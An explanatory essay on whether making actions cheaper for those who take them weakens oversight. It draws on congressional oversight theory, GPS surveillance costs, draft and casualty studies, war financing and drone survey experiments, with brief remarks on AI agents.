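# Does cheaper, automated action weaken oversight? Drone strikes, automated government decisions and AI agents

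## How overseers decide what to look at, and the claim about cost

Oversight means that one person or body checks what another does and has the standing to question, correct or stop it. Legislatures oversee government departments, courts oversee the police, and auditors and managers oversee other people's accounts and work. None of these overseers can look at everything, and whether anyone looks at an action may depend a lot on what it costs. Suppose federal agents want to follow a suspect's car for four weeks. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014), an essay on American privacy law, estimates that using five cars with an agent in each would cost about $184,800, and putting a GPS tracker on the suspect's car about $240. The agents learn roughly the same thing either way, and the driver loses roughly the same privacy. But somebody has to approve, staff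 and account for the five cars, while the tracker costs less than one agent's working day.

What happens to oversight when technology makes an action cheap for those who take it without reducing the harm to other people? One answer is that scrutiny weakens, because overseers used to look when an action cost them something, and now it costs them nothing. Scrutiny here means asking, investigating, debating, voting and reviewing, as distinct from the power to stop the action, which an overseer can hold for years without using. People have the same worry about armed drones, computer systems that raise debts against welfare claimants, and AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in software or in the world with little step-by-step direction. The worry is plausible enough that people often assert it without checking. Whether it is true depends first on how overseers choose where to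 look.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1946 the US Congress required its committees by statute to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies they oversaw. No committee could do that literally. Watching an agency directly takes time that legislators could spend on something else. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) point out in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* that it also defeats much of the purpose of having an agency. A legislator who follows every step of the experts' work loses the savings from delegating it.

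According to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016), the political scientist Morris Fiorina argued in the 1980s that members of Congress have little electoral incentive to do oversight, because it takes effort and wins few votes. The benefits also go to everyone, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. In the Wilson Center's *Congressional Oversight*, a former House committee staff member recalled leaving a 1978 workshop eager to do oversight and wondering why most members were turned off by doing it regularly.

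*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gave political science its standard account of how legislators decide what to examine. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to catch violations and discourage others. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and then waits for complaints.

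The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members and their staff, gives an example of each. The yearly budget hearings are a patrol, because subcommittees question agency leaders about performance and plans whether or not anything has gone wrong. The veterans' hospital scandal of 2014 was a fire alarm. CNN and the veterans department's inspector general reported long waits for care at some facilities and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists. Members of both parties then opened investigations, and Congress passed a law.

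Legislators prefer alarms for reasons that McCubbins later gave in *Abdication or Delegation?*. Waiting for complaints saves them time. The complaints that reach them are, almost by definition, about things their constituents care about, and they can claim credit for fixing them, whereas a patrol might find problems that matter to none of their voters. Relying on alarms also shifts much of the burden of monitoring to interest groups, as Magazinnik notes in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, lecture slides on the 1984 paper. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that what looked like neglect was a sensible division of labour, and that agencies were highly accountable to Congress.

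That conclusion depends on who can raise the alarm. US agencies must announce a planned rule and take comments before they decide, so interested groups can object. McCubbins observed that members of Congress suffer no political harm if only some groups take part, or even if participation is stacked, because diffuse groups that stay silent while their interests are at stake seldom become an electoral force. McCubbins offered this as a reason the system suits legislators. But it is a serious gap for people outside the system, such as a farmer abroad whose house is destroyed by a drone strike and who has no member of Congress to write to.

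An own-side cost is a loss to those who act or to the people their overseers answer to, and includes dead soldiers, taxes and staff hours. Outside harm is a loss to people whom neither the actor nor the overseer has to answer to. Fire alarms detect own-side costs well, but they detect outside harm only when somebody who can get overseers' attention, such as a newspaper, a charity or a lawyer, takes up the outsiders' case.

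Alarms can also be false. The people who know most about an agency's work usually want something from it, and they may mislead the legislator who relies on them. Lupia and McCubbins built a formal model of this problem. An informant tells a legislator that an agency's proposal is better, or worse, for her than the policy already in place, and she has to decide what to believe. They found four conditions that can help her learn something:

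- the informant faces a penalty for lying;
- the informant probably wants the same outcome as she does;
- someone else may check the informant's claim;
- somebody with inside knowledge has taken an action that was visibly costly.

Outside a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient. If all four are absent, the overseer learns nothing from the alarm. If she also lacks the resources to investigate herself, she has in effect handed over her authority. Cheap technology threatens the costly action condition.

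### What a cost does for an overseer

When action is costly, a legislator can infer something about the size of an agency's proposal before reading it. Suppose policies lie on a line from 0 to 1, with the existing policy at *sq* and the agency's proposal at *o*. The agency prefers policies closer to its own ideal point, and it bears a cost *c* to make a proposal. Moving from *sq* to *o* can bring policy closer to that ideal by at most |*o* − *sq*|, so an agency that bears the cost and expects to come out ahead must be proposing a change larger than *c*. If *c* drops to zero, the legislator can no longer tell from the existence of a proposal whether the stakes are large or trivial. Even when *c* is high, she learns only about the size of the change and still has to find out whether it is good or bad.

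In practice a cost can bring on scrutiny, or make it possible, in three ways, and arguments about automation tend to run them together.

The cost of an action can alert overseers when the people who bear it complain. The first congressional investigation of the executive branch began this way. In November 1791, a coalition of Native American tribes defeated a US force under General Arthur St. Clair, a loss so large that Congress didn't need routine monitoring to notice it. The House of Representatives set up a special committee, asked the general and the secretary of war to testify, and requested the administration's papers.

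A large cost can also act as a gate, because the actor must ask for consent, money or people before going ahead. The US Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law, so an agency that wants to do something expensive must first go to Congress and explain itself. Losing the gate is arguably worse than losing the alarm, because the alarm comes only after the damage is done.

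Finally, a cost can keep the number of actions small enough for someone to review. A tax office that checks returns by hand can open only as many cases as its staff can handle, so a supervisor can read a fair share of the files without waiting for a complaint or a request for permission.

The five-car tail is subject to three checks. A supervisor has to release the agents, other squads notice that they are short of people, and the bureau can run only a few such operations at a time. The tracker removes all three. A rule can restore one check without the others. A warrant requirement, for instance, means that someone must again approve the surveillance, but if judges can approve warrants quickly, the number of people under watch may still grow beyond what anyone can review.

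### Four meanings of "costless"

People who say that automation makes an action costless can mean quite different things, and only some of them are a problem for oversight.

Some automated actions cost almost nothing and hurt no one, such as a program saving a spare copy of a document every ten minutes. It is good if overseers stop paying attention to such a program, since they have better uses for their time. Any argument that treats falling attention as bad in itself is wrong about cases like this one.

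Other actions put little burden on the actor but harm somebody else. The GPS tracker is one example, as are most of the cases that worry people. The alarm may never sound in these cases, because the people harmed are not the people the overseer hears from.

An action can also take little effort at first but have serious consequences later. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automated the raising of welfare debts, initially saved staff time but later caused legal and political trouble. In such cases the alarm still reaches overseers, but late, and harm accumulates in the meantime.

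Some actions do little harm on average but occasionally go badly wrong. Suppose a manager lets an AI agent change files without asking, and one change in a thousand wipes out something important. The chance that a hundred changes are all safe is 0.999 to the hundredth power, or about 90 per cent. So a manager who has seen a hundred safe changes has learned very little about the danger, though she will probably feel that she has learned a lot. Overseers who decide what to check from past complaints are poorly placed to notice this kind of risk, even when their own side would suffer the loss.

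### Cheap tracking as a worked example

Police surveillance is a good example of a disappearing limit because Bankston and Soltani estimated its cost. They calculated that an average FBI agent's salary, benefits and extra pay came to $50 an hour, then added running costs such as fuel, tracking subscriptions and the fees that phone companies charged the police for location data.

| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
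|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $50 |
| Five agents on foot, covertly | $250 | $250 |
| One car with two agents | $105 | $105 |
| Five cars, covertly | $275 | $275 |
| Radio beeper and one car | $113 | $105 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the carrier | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

Wages make up almost all of the cost in the upper rows. A radio beeper, the technology of the 1970s and 1980s, lets two agents do the work of five, but they still have to sit in a car for as long as the surveillance lasts. With GPS, two agents work only an hour to fit the device and an hour to remove it, which comes to $200, and the service fee is about $40 a month. A day of tracking costs the same $240 as four weeks, so once the device is on the car, stopping early saves no money.

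The estimates leave out the price of the equipment and the time spent reading and using the location data. The cost gap between whole investigations is therefore smaller than the table suggests, but it would have to be many times smaller to change the conclusion.

The four-week example comes from a real case, *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which investigators had used a GPS device to follow a suspect's car for 28 days. In a separate Supreme Court opinion that three other justices joined, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Police rarely carried out long surveillance because it was difficult and expensive, and only an unusually important investigation could justify the expense. Cost was mainly a limit here, but also partly a gate, since someone had to decide that a case was important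 enough. The legal scholar Harry Surden had already described such barriers as "structural" rights, which protect people without being written into law and can vanish when technology changes.

Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts replace the lost barrier with a legal one. Under their rule of thumb, a new tracking technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs no more than a tenth as much as the old one. They admitted that the factor of ten was somewhat arbitrary, but it fits the precedents. The Court had allowed beeper tracking on public roads, and a covert five-car tail costs only about 2.5 times as much as a beeper. A month of beeper tracking, however, costs nearly 300 times as much as a month of GPS tracking.

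This only partly supports the claim that cheap action escapes oversight. The cost of tracking fell sharply and the technique spread. In a survey of more than seventy American police agencies, published in 2012, 83 per cent said they used GPS to track suspects. But the Supreme Court, the most powerful overseer available, did examine the practice, and all nine justices held that the tracking in *Jones* was a search under the Constitution. In many cases the FBI then went back to using teams of six to eight agents, so the ruling restored much of the old cost.

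However, the tracking in *Jones* came before a court because prosecutors had charged Jones, and a defendant has a reason to object to the evidence and a judge who must hear the objection. A driver whom the police track for a month and never charge may not find out, and cheap tracking reaches many people who will never be defendants.

### The argument in five premises

The claim about cost has five premises. Each could be false while the others are true, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

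1. Own-side costs draw scrutiny. This would be wrong if overseers looked just as hard at actions that cost their side nothing, or if something else decided when they look. Party rivalry is the obvious candidate in a legislature. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, lists partisan incentives among the motives that earlier research had found behind congressional investigations, along with institutional, individual and policy ones. A fair test has to ask whether scrutiny rises after deaths or bills even when the same party controls both the legislature and the executive.

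2. Automation removes own-side costs but not outside harm. It may not remove them. The costs can move instead, from caseworkers to engineers, appeals and lawsuits, where an overseer might still feel them. Or automation may reduce the harm along with the cost, for example by making fewer mistakes than tired staff do, and then less scrutiny could be perfectly reasonable. Both the harm per action and the total matter here. A system that halves the harm of each action and multiplies the number of actions by ten leaves outsiders with five times as much harm as before.

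3. Scrutiny then falls. This is probably the hardest premise to test, because scrutiny is hard to count. Selin found that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed, so a drop in hearings alone proves little if letters, briefings and reporting requirements have taken their place. Secrecy is a rival explanation, since an action that needs few people is also easier to hide. The premise would be in trouble if overseers paid the same attention to cheap and costly versions of one action, or if, as in *Jones*, the cheapness itself brought them in.

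4. Actors then act more often, or with worse results. Economists call the underlying mechanism moral hazard, which means taking more risk, or acting more often, because someone else bears the cost. The textbook case is the driver who gets careless after buying insurance. A rise in numbers would not be enough to show it, because people do more of anything when the price falls, with or without an overseer. The extra actions would have to include ones that an attentive overseer would have stopped or changed.

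That requires scrutiny to have made a difference in the first place, and the evidence is mixed. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on how agencies behave, even though Congress is not well designed for overseeing them. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, found that hearings lowered an agency's rate of improper payments in later years, but only slightly. These payments, which is money that agencies pay out wrongly, came to $247 billion in fiscal year 2022. Across the programmes that had to audit their payments, the average rate rose from 4.0 per cent in 2005 to 5.9 per cent in 2021, despite decades of hearings and several new laws.

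Ban and Hill measured the effect of hearings beyond that of the standing threat of one, and that threat may account for much of oversight's effect. If it does not, losing scrutiny does less harm than the argument assumes. They also found that recorded improper payments rose in the year of a hearing, most likely because officials were searching harder. A rise in recorded harm can therefore be a sign of closer scrutiny.

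5. AI agents share the features that matter. They may share only some of them. If an agent's mistakes land mostly on the person using it, that person will complain, and the old alarm works. Software also leaves records, and other software can read them, so automation might make police patrols cheap for the first time. The premise needs the cost of acting to fall faster than the cost of checking.

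## Do legislators respond to costs that reach them?

The first premise, that own-side costs draw scrutiny, is plausible but hard to test. Legislators whose districts send many soldiers to a war may criticise it more than their colleagues, but those districts may also differ in income, religion or party, and any of these could explain the criticism. A good test needs a cost that falls on some legislators and not others, more or less by chance. The US draft in the twentieth century was such a cost, because it applied only to men of certain ages, and legislators do not choose whether they have sons or daughters.

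### Sons, daughters and the draft

In *No Kin in the Game*, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017) compared how members of Congress with draft-age sons and members with draft-age daughters voted on conscription. They used 248 votes between 1917 and 1974, covering both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. They relied mostly on newspaper reports from the same week to work out which side of each vote favoured the draft, since this was not always obvious from the measure itself. For example, isolationists backed a 1917 amendment that let the president conscript 500,000 men if too few volunteered within 90 days, because the original bill would have drafted men without calling for volunteers first.

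They could determine the direction of 140 votes. They analysed 37 of these separately because those votes concerned changes to the age limits. Raising the limit from 30 to 35 clearly hurts a legislator with a son of 32, but it may help one with a son of 22, because the son would share the risk with more men. The main results rest on the other 103 votes.

The study treats a legislator's vote *V* as a weighted sum of four influences:

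*V* = α₁*M* + α₂*P* + α₃*F* + θ*R*

Here *M* is what the legislator's voters want, *P* is what the party wants, *F* is the legislator's own fixed ideology and *R* is any private gain or loss from the vote. Standard accounts of Congress leave out *R*. A child's sex changes *R* and, on average, nothing else, so if parents of sons vote differently from parents of daughters, θ must be above zero. To check that the two groups were otherwise similar, McGuirk and colleagues compared them by party, chamber, age, time in office and income, and found no significant differences.

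Legislators voted for conscription 58 per cent of the time. Having a draft-age son lowered support by 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the controls. That is a large effect for Congress, where belonging to the president's party raised support by about 11 points. The true effect may be larger, because some parents of daughters presumably had a son-in-law at risk. Among legislators with exactly one son, support was 18.8 points higher if the son was just above the proposed upper age limit than if he was just below it. Legislators with exactly one daughter showed no such difference.

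The risk to any one son was fairly small. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a registered man had about a 0.2 per cent chance of dying in battle. But service could also damage his health or career, and a parent might use up political favours to keep him out of it.

The gap could come from learning or from self-interest, and the difference matters for the argument about oversight. A legislator whose son might be drafted has a motive to find out what conscription does to people, and may come to oppose it on behalf of other families too. In that case, the risk to the son would lead to better oversight. But what the legislator had learned would still be true after the son turned 31, so the opposition should last. McGuirk and colleagues therefore followed legislators as their youngest sons passed the upper age limit, and compared them with legislators whose daughters passed it. Support for conscription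 was 12.7 points higher a year after a son aged out than a year before. The single-year estimates are imprecise, but the increase was about as large three years on. Legislators apparently stopped objecting when their own sons were safe, which suggests self-interest rather than learning.

McGuirk and colleagues identified well-known hawks and doves in each Congress and checked how often other legislators sided with the hawks when the two camps split. Legislators with draft-age sons did so less often on draft votes, but on votes unrelated to the draft the difference was close to zero. This makes the main result more believable, because it rules out the possibility that having sons of that age makes legislators more dovish in general. It is also discouraging for anyone who hopes that a personal stake will get overseers to examine a whole policy, since these legislators resisted only the measures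 that put their sons at risk.

A roll-call vote is also a poor measure of scrutiny, because it records how a legislator voted but not whether she questioned a general, read a report or asked for a hearing. The study is very good evidence that legislators respond to a burden that falls on them personally, but much weaker evidence that they scrutinize more closely as a result.

Legislators who respond to a personal stake do not necessarily make good decisions. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that if every legislator had had a child at risk of being drafted, 30 of the 88 votes that supporters of conscription won would have gone the other way. By their estimate, the Senate would have voted to effectively end the draft in 1970 and to leave southeast Asia in 1971, which many people would now call improvements. But the study also covers a 1941 vote, a few months before Pearl Harbor, that kept draftees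 in service for 18 more months, and legislators worried about their own children might well have got that one wrong. Voters did not always reward legislators with draft-age sons, who were less likely to win re-election during the First World War, when the draft was popular.

### Deaths in the district

Most own-side costs reach legislators through their voters, which is closer to how a fire alarm works. In *Responding to War on Capitol Hill*, Kriner and Shen (2014) studied one such cost, American casualties in the Iraq War. They coded more than 7,500 House floor speeches on the war from 2003 to 2010 and compared the criticism in them with casualties nationwide and in each member's district. Speeches are a better measure of scrutiny than votes because debate is part of scrutiny.

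Democrats criticised the war more when the nation's war deaths rose and less when they fell, while Republican criticism did not follow the national figures. Kriner (2014), in *Congressional opinions of war change with the events on the battlefield*, attributes this difference to what each party stood to gain. The opposition can attack the president's conduct of the war but worries about seeming disloyal to the troops, and a month with many deaths gives it an opportunity to criticise. Members of the president's own party, as Republicans were until 2009, gain little by attacking him because damage to the party's name hurts them too.

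In both parties, members whose districts lost more soldiers became more critical of the war, though Republicans from hard-hit districts still criticised it sparingly. This is probably the best answer to the objection that party rivalry explains all scrutiny. Party seems to have determined whether members spoke up at all and how much they responded to the country's losses, but losses in their own districts had a separate effect.

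The evidence from district casualties is weaker than the evidence from legislators' sons and daughters, because the districts that lose soldiers are not a random sample of the country. Kriner and Shen also found that Democrats from high-casualty districts were more likely than other Democrats to vote against the war. People represented by outspoken critics of the war were more likely to think it was a mistake. Kriner interprets this as members changing their constituents' minds, though the critics may partly have been following their constituents' opinions.

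The public also has to hear about casualties before it can react to them. *Losing on the Home Front?*, a study of the war in Afghanistan, found that battlefield casualties increased news coverage of the conflict and public demand for withdrawal. When a major sporting match took place around the same time, coverage fell and the casualties had much less effect on opinion.

Members' own military experience also makes a difference. In *Military Experience and Casualty Sensitivity in Elite Discourse* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2025), Kenwick, a political scientist at Rutgers University, used computational text analysis on 36,456 congressional speeches from 2001 to 2014 that mentioned the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Members who had never served spoke more negatively about the wars after casualties in their constituencies, but veterans did not, although they were no more hawkish or dovish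 overall.

Kenwick's explanation is that veterans know more about war and have the standing of experts, so they are slower to change their views. If the difference comes from knowledge, non-veterans learned something from local deaths that veterans had already taken into account, and the deaths influenced them partly as information. But it may come from standing, which could have protected veterans from angry voters. The speeches don't show which explanation is right. In either case, an overseer's response to such losses depends on what she already knows and whom she has to fear, and party can still outweigh both. The Republic, an Indiana newspaper, reported that when Congress first voted on the Iran war in 2026, members split mostly by party, even though veterans on both sides had deep reservations.

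Costs can also make legislators avoid decisions about a war. Kriner notes that Congress has repeatedly been unwilling to use its formal powers to curb military actions it disagrees with. Hulme (2025), in *War and Responsibility*, emphasises lawmakers' strong incentives to avoid blame for military action. A member who criticises a war on the House floor can claim to have been right if it goes badly, but a recorded vote to start or end the war leaves her answerable for what follows. Rising casualties may well lead members to speak against a war more often without leading Congress to make more decisions about it.

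All of this evidence comes from wars in which Americans were dying. Members whose districts had no recent deaths come closest to overseers unaffected by casualties, but they still heard national casualty reports and their colleagues' speeches. The evidence therefore doesn't show how they would have behaved if no American had been dying anywhere. Survey experiments on drones come closer to testing that, at least for the public.

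### Paying by tax or by debt

Money is the other large cost of war, and governments can choose when the public feels it. According to Fortune (2026), the top rate of US income tax reached 77 per cent by 1918, and President Truman gave more than 200 speeches in favour of funding the Korean War with taxes. Linda Bilmes, who studies public finance at Harvard, told NPR (2026) that wartime presidents from Wilson to Johnson raised taxes so that the public would feel the cost and consider whether the war was worth it. President George W. Bush instead cut taxes in 2001 and 2003, and paid for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq entirely by borrowing.

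Borrowing to fund a war delays its cost and adds interest. *Here's how much the war in Afghanistan cost* (Knickmeyer, 2021) reported that the United States had borrowed about $2 trillion for the direct costs of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq by 2020, and that interest could reach as much as $6.5 trillion by 2050. The taxpayers who pay that interest will find it hard to tell how much of their taxes went to the wars, and by then it will be too late to object to the wars.

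The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in *Taxing Wars* that borrowing has weakened democratic control over war. In *How Are America's Wars Financed?*, a roundtable on the book, Tankel summarizes Kreps's explanation of why war taxes disappeared. Since 1945 the United States has fought only limited wars, which seem less urgent to most Americans than the Second World War did. Americans also got used to higher peacetime taxes and became less willing to pay extra for war, so leaders who wanted to fight anyway borrowed. Kreps calls these "hide-and-seek" wars, in contrast to "Liberty Bond" wars, which leaders financed by appealing to the public's willingness to sacrifice.

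President Johnson's handling of Vietnam fits this account. In the Niskanen Center's podcast *How Debt Finance Leads to War and Defense Spending* (2018), Kreps said that Johnson's advisers told him the country needed to pay for the war. He put off a war tax because he feared it would reduce support for the war and make people scrutinise his social programmes. Johnson, an experienced politician, evidently expected a cost to draw scrutiny and was willing to run up debt to avoid that scrutiny.

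This also means that simply comparing wars funded by taxes with wars funded by borrowing would mislead. If leaders levy taxes only for wars that people already support, taxed wars will look popular whatever the tax does. The choice is also partisan. In *Political Parties at War*, a study of American war finance from 1789 to 2010, Flores-Macías and Kreps (2013) found that differences between the parties over taxation accounted for whether the country taxed or borrowed. War taxes redistribute money, often for years afterwards, so each party used them to serve its own supporters. A fierce debate in Congress about a war tax may therefore be mostly about the tax rather than the war.

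Experiments avoid the first problem by asking different people about the same war while varying how it is paid for. Flores-Macías and Kreps (2017) did this in the United States and the United Kingdom in *Borrowing Support for War*. Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War* reports that they asked more than 5,000 people about a hypothetical war, varying the type of conflict and whether the government would tax or borrow to fund it. Support was 11 points lower on average, and up to 16 points lower, with a tax than with borrowing. Kreps gives the example of support falling from 50 per cent to about 35, which would leave a clear majority not supporting the war. The gap appeared in both countries, for each type of war and among supporters of different parties. Kreps also said that opposition to a war tax in France was within a point or two of the American figure.

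However, a tax's effect on support for war depends on who pays it. *Self-interest, partisanship, and the conditional influence of taxation on support for war* (Kriner, Lechase and Cappella Zielinski, 2018) reports two US survey experiments in which broad taxes that fall most heavily on people with low incomes reduced support for a war, while taxes aimed at the wealthy did not. Self-interest explained only part of this pattern, since people also took cues from their party. The finding is a problem for the argument from history, because very few people pay a top rate of 77 or 92 per cent, so a high top rate does not show that the general public felt the cost of a war.

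The experiments also measure support for war, not oversight of it. Someone who turns against a war on hearing about a tax may have thought harder about the war, or may just dislike paying taxes. Legislators then have to notice the change in support and act on it. Voters can also object to a war without a tax. Anthony Dworkin, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, points out that the Iraq War did a great deal to win Barack Obama the presidency in 2008, although the government had borrowed the money for it. Americans were still dying in Iraq, and those deaths could turn voters against the war even without a tax.

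### Did Congress ask fewer questions?

Knickmeyer's figures come closer to measuring scrutiny. During the Vietnam War, members of the Senate subcommittee that handles defence spending addressed the war's costs 42 times. By the summer of 2021, after almost 20 years of fighting, its members had mentioned the costs of the Afghanistan and Iraq wars five times. Members of the Senate Finance Committee, which is responsible for taxes, had mentioned them once.

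The drop is large and in the direction the first premise predicts. But Vietnam, unlike the later wars, had a war tax and conscripts, and it killed far more Americans. The tally doesn't show which of these differences led senators to ask about money, or whether they asked about it in other committees.

Bilmes (2025), in *The Ghost Budget*, argues that the way the United States paid for its wars after 2001 reduced oversight and accountability and prolonged the fighting. She attributes this to a combination of debt, poor accounting, private contractors and "emergency" appropriations, so her account does not isolate the effect of borrowing. Congress still had to pass the emergency appropriations, but according to Bilmes they received less scrutiny than the ordinary budget would have.

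Other work suggests that oversight was already in decline. The political scientist Linda Fowler counted public and secret hearings of the Senate's armed services and foreign relations committees since the mid-twentieth century. *Congressional Oversight of US Foreign Relations and National Security?* (Anderson, 2015), a review of her book, reports that the number had fallen significantly since the mid-1990s, and that the committees scrutinised the Iraq and Afghanistan wars less than they had earlier major wars. Fowler's explanations include senators' fading interest in time-consuming committee work, committee members who favour presidential authority, and a wish to shield presidents, particularly Republican ones. Anderson cautions that a count of meetings is a poor guide to their quality, especially when they are secret.

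Hearings began to decline several years before the United States invaded Afghanistan, so the borrowing that financed that war and its low American death toll cannot have started the decline, though they may have made it worse. Senators who were already losing interest in hearings would probably have held fewer of them on the war even if their voters had been paying for it.

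## Does removing the risk make people readier to use force?

Survey experiments can show how people behave when nobody on their own side is in danger, which the studies of wartime casualties could not. They do this by varying whether drones or soldiers will carry out a planned attack. The results bear mainly on the fourth premise, that actors use force more often when their own side risks nothing, because they show whether the public would allow it.

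### How much support a safer weapon adds

In 2012 the political scientist James Igoe Walsh asked 1,248 Americans to read a news story about a planned attack on terrorist camps in Yemen. In the basic version, drones would carry out the attack, which would probably succeed and would kill no American soldiers or civilians. Each of the other versions made one thing worse. Either the attack became a raid with about 25 American casualties, the drones would probably fail, or they would kill civilians. Every change lowered support, with probable failure lowering it least and civilian deaths most. Walsh had not expected this result, which meant that respondents valued the lives of foreign civilians at least as highly as those of American soldiers.

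The raid differed from the basic version in both its weapon and its casualties, so the experiment could not separate their effects. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, compared weapons more carefully. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to imagine being secretary of defence and to choose between two proposed attacks in each of five rounds. They randomly varied six features of each attack, including the weapon, the target, the chance of success and the likelihood of civilian deaths. This let them estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose an attack, averaged over combinations of the other features.

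People were more likely to choose an attack by drones than one by ground troops. However, this choice mattered less to them than the risk of civilian deaths or the attack's chance of success. Republicans were more willing than Democrats to authorise attacks in general, but both preferred drones to ground troops.

In another experiment, Walsh and Schulzke gave people a news story about al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. Depending on the version, the United States would attack with drones, which put no American personnel at risk; with crewed aircraft, which the militants probably could not shoot down; or with paratroopers. Many people supported the attack in every version. In a representative sample, after adjustment for party, age and other characteristics, the odds of giving the strongest support were 28 per cent lower for people who read about paratroopers than for those who read about drones. For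 example, if 40 per cent of the drone group had given that answer, about 32 per cent of the paratrooper group would have. Without the adjustment, the gap was smaller and only marginally significant, though it was larger in a second sample of 1,202 people from an online labour market.

Support for crewed aircraft was about the same as for drones in both experiments, probably because militants had posed little danger to American pilots for decades. If low risk does increase public support for force, most of that increase apparently came from conventional air power, before drones arrived.

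### What people infer from the weapon

Presidents may prefer drones where ground troops would be in particular danger, so people who read about a drone strike may imagine a different conflict from people who read about paratroopers. Either the weapon or the imagined conflict could then explain why one group is more supportive.

McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, tried to remove this problem. In three experiments that repeated and extended the earlier research, they led people to believe that the weather had determined whether the attack would use drones or ground troops. Support for the attack then did not differ between drones and ground troops.

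The experiments therefore detected no remaining effect. A small one may still exist, since the original effect was itself hard to distinguish from chance. But the result seriously weakens the idea that people support an attack simply because their own soldiers will be safe. In real conflicts leaders do choose the weapon, and people can draw conclusions from the choice. A president might therefore still win more support by announcing a drone strike than a raid, but partly because of what people assume about the conflict.

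By contrast, *Prone to Drone*, a dissertation from Purdue University, found that people saw drones as less risky than ground forces and that this raised their support for using force. Any such finding is open to McDonald and Walsh's objection unless the experiment gives people a reason for the choice of weapon that is unrelated to the conflict.

People can prefer drones to soldiers without wanting more attacks. *Weird Birds* (Schulman, 2018), a paper on how American officials think about drones, describes a survey by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald in which Americans were more likely to support unmanned than manned attacks. That preference did not necessarily make them more willing to use force overall, and they preferred manned attacks when the risk to civilians was high.

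### Does safety make people careless?

Moral hazard would make people support a safe attack even when they had little need of one. Walsh and Schulzke tested this with a story about American forces helping Iraqi troops defend a bridge from militants. They varied the weapon as before. They also told half the respondents that alternatives, such as dropping weapons to the Iraqis or flying in more Iraqi soldiers, would probably work, and told the other half that they probably would not.

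Good alternatives reduced support for all three kinds of attack, making people 10 to 20 per cent less likely to approve. The reduction was largest for ground troops, but the differences between weapons were small enough to be due to chance. If drones made people careless, good alternatives should have reduced support for sending ground troops but made little difference to support for drone strikes.

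This is fairly good evidence that people do not become careless about drone strikes when they know that an alternative would work. But in the experiment, the researchers told them so. Voters usually have to learn about alternatives from a journalist, an official or a legislator, and the worry is that fewer people will ask about them when action is cheaper.

People can also react strongly when a supposedly safe weapon causes harm. In another experiment, Walsh and Schulzke described a planned strike, asked people how satisfied they were with the plan, and then told all of them that the strike had killed civilians. Satisfaction fell by 0.63 points on a five-point scale among people who had read about a precise drone strike. It hardly changed among those who had read about a less precise type of bombing, with civilians making up 35 or 50 per cent of the people killed in similar attacks. The drone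 group also favoured higher compensation for the victims' families.

A precise strike by a crewed aircraft caused almost as much disappointment, so the promise of precision probably mattered more than the absence of a pilot. Governments that advertise precise weapons may therefore make the public less forgiving of mistakes, which would help overseers if the public heard about those mistakes. But Schulman notes that for many years US policy was to deny that some drone operations had taken place.

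### Readier to start, slower to escalate

Most of these experiments involve militants who can do little to an aircraft. But a state can shoot one down, and the country that sent it must then decide how to respond. Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald (2017) examined this situation in *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, a survey experiment for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington. They described a territorial dispute between two countries and asked half the respondents about drones and half about crewed aircraft.

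People were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft into the disputed territory when there was a 50 per cent chance of losing them. They were also more willing to shoot down the other country's drones than its crewed aircraft. But they were less willing to retaliate after losing a drone of their own. Among Americans in an online sample, 64 per cent would have shot down the adversary's next military plane after losing a crewed aircraft, compared with 23 per cent after losing a drone.

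The evidence about sending aircraft is weaker than the evidence about retaliation. CNAS reports that almost 52 per cent of the American sample approved of sending drones and about 10 points fewer approved of sending crewed aircraft. It calls the difference statistically significant, but the two groups together had only 259 people, and a gap of that size could well be chance. But the same preference appeared among 656 people with a strong interest in security, nearly half of whom had served in the military, and in an online sample of 263 Indians. The Indians were much readier than the Americans to retaliate for a lost drone, so the American reluctance to escalate may not be universal.

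*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) used war games to study how 28 people with military experience would respond to the loss of an aircraft. They formed seven teams, each acting as an American military planning group. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams lost a drone, and three lost a crewed aircraft and the four people on board. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

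All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Seven teams is a small sample, but if three of them would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance that those three would all get the crewed aircraft was only 1 in 35. The drone teams worried that doing nothing would encourage another attack, so they proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a higher state of alert. One of them agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator", the type of drone it had lost.

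Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the aircraft's pilot had been rescued. So deaths cannot fully explain the difference. Officers may respond differently from elected politicians, who have to think about voters, but some real events fit the pattern. Russia publicly ignored the loss of a drone that Turkey shot down in October 2015. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

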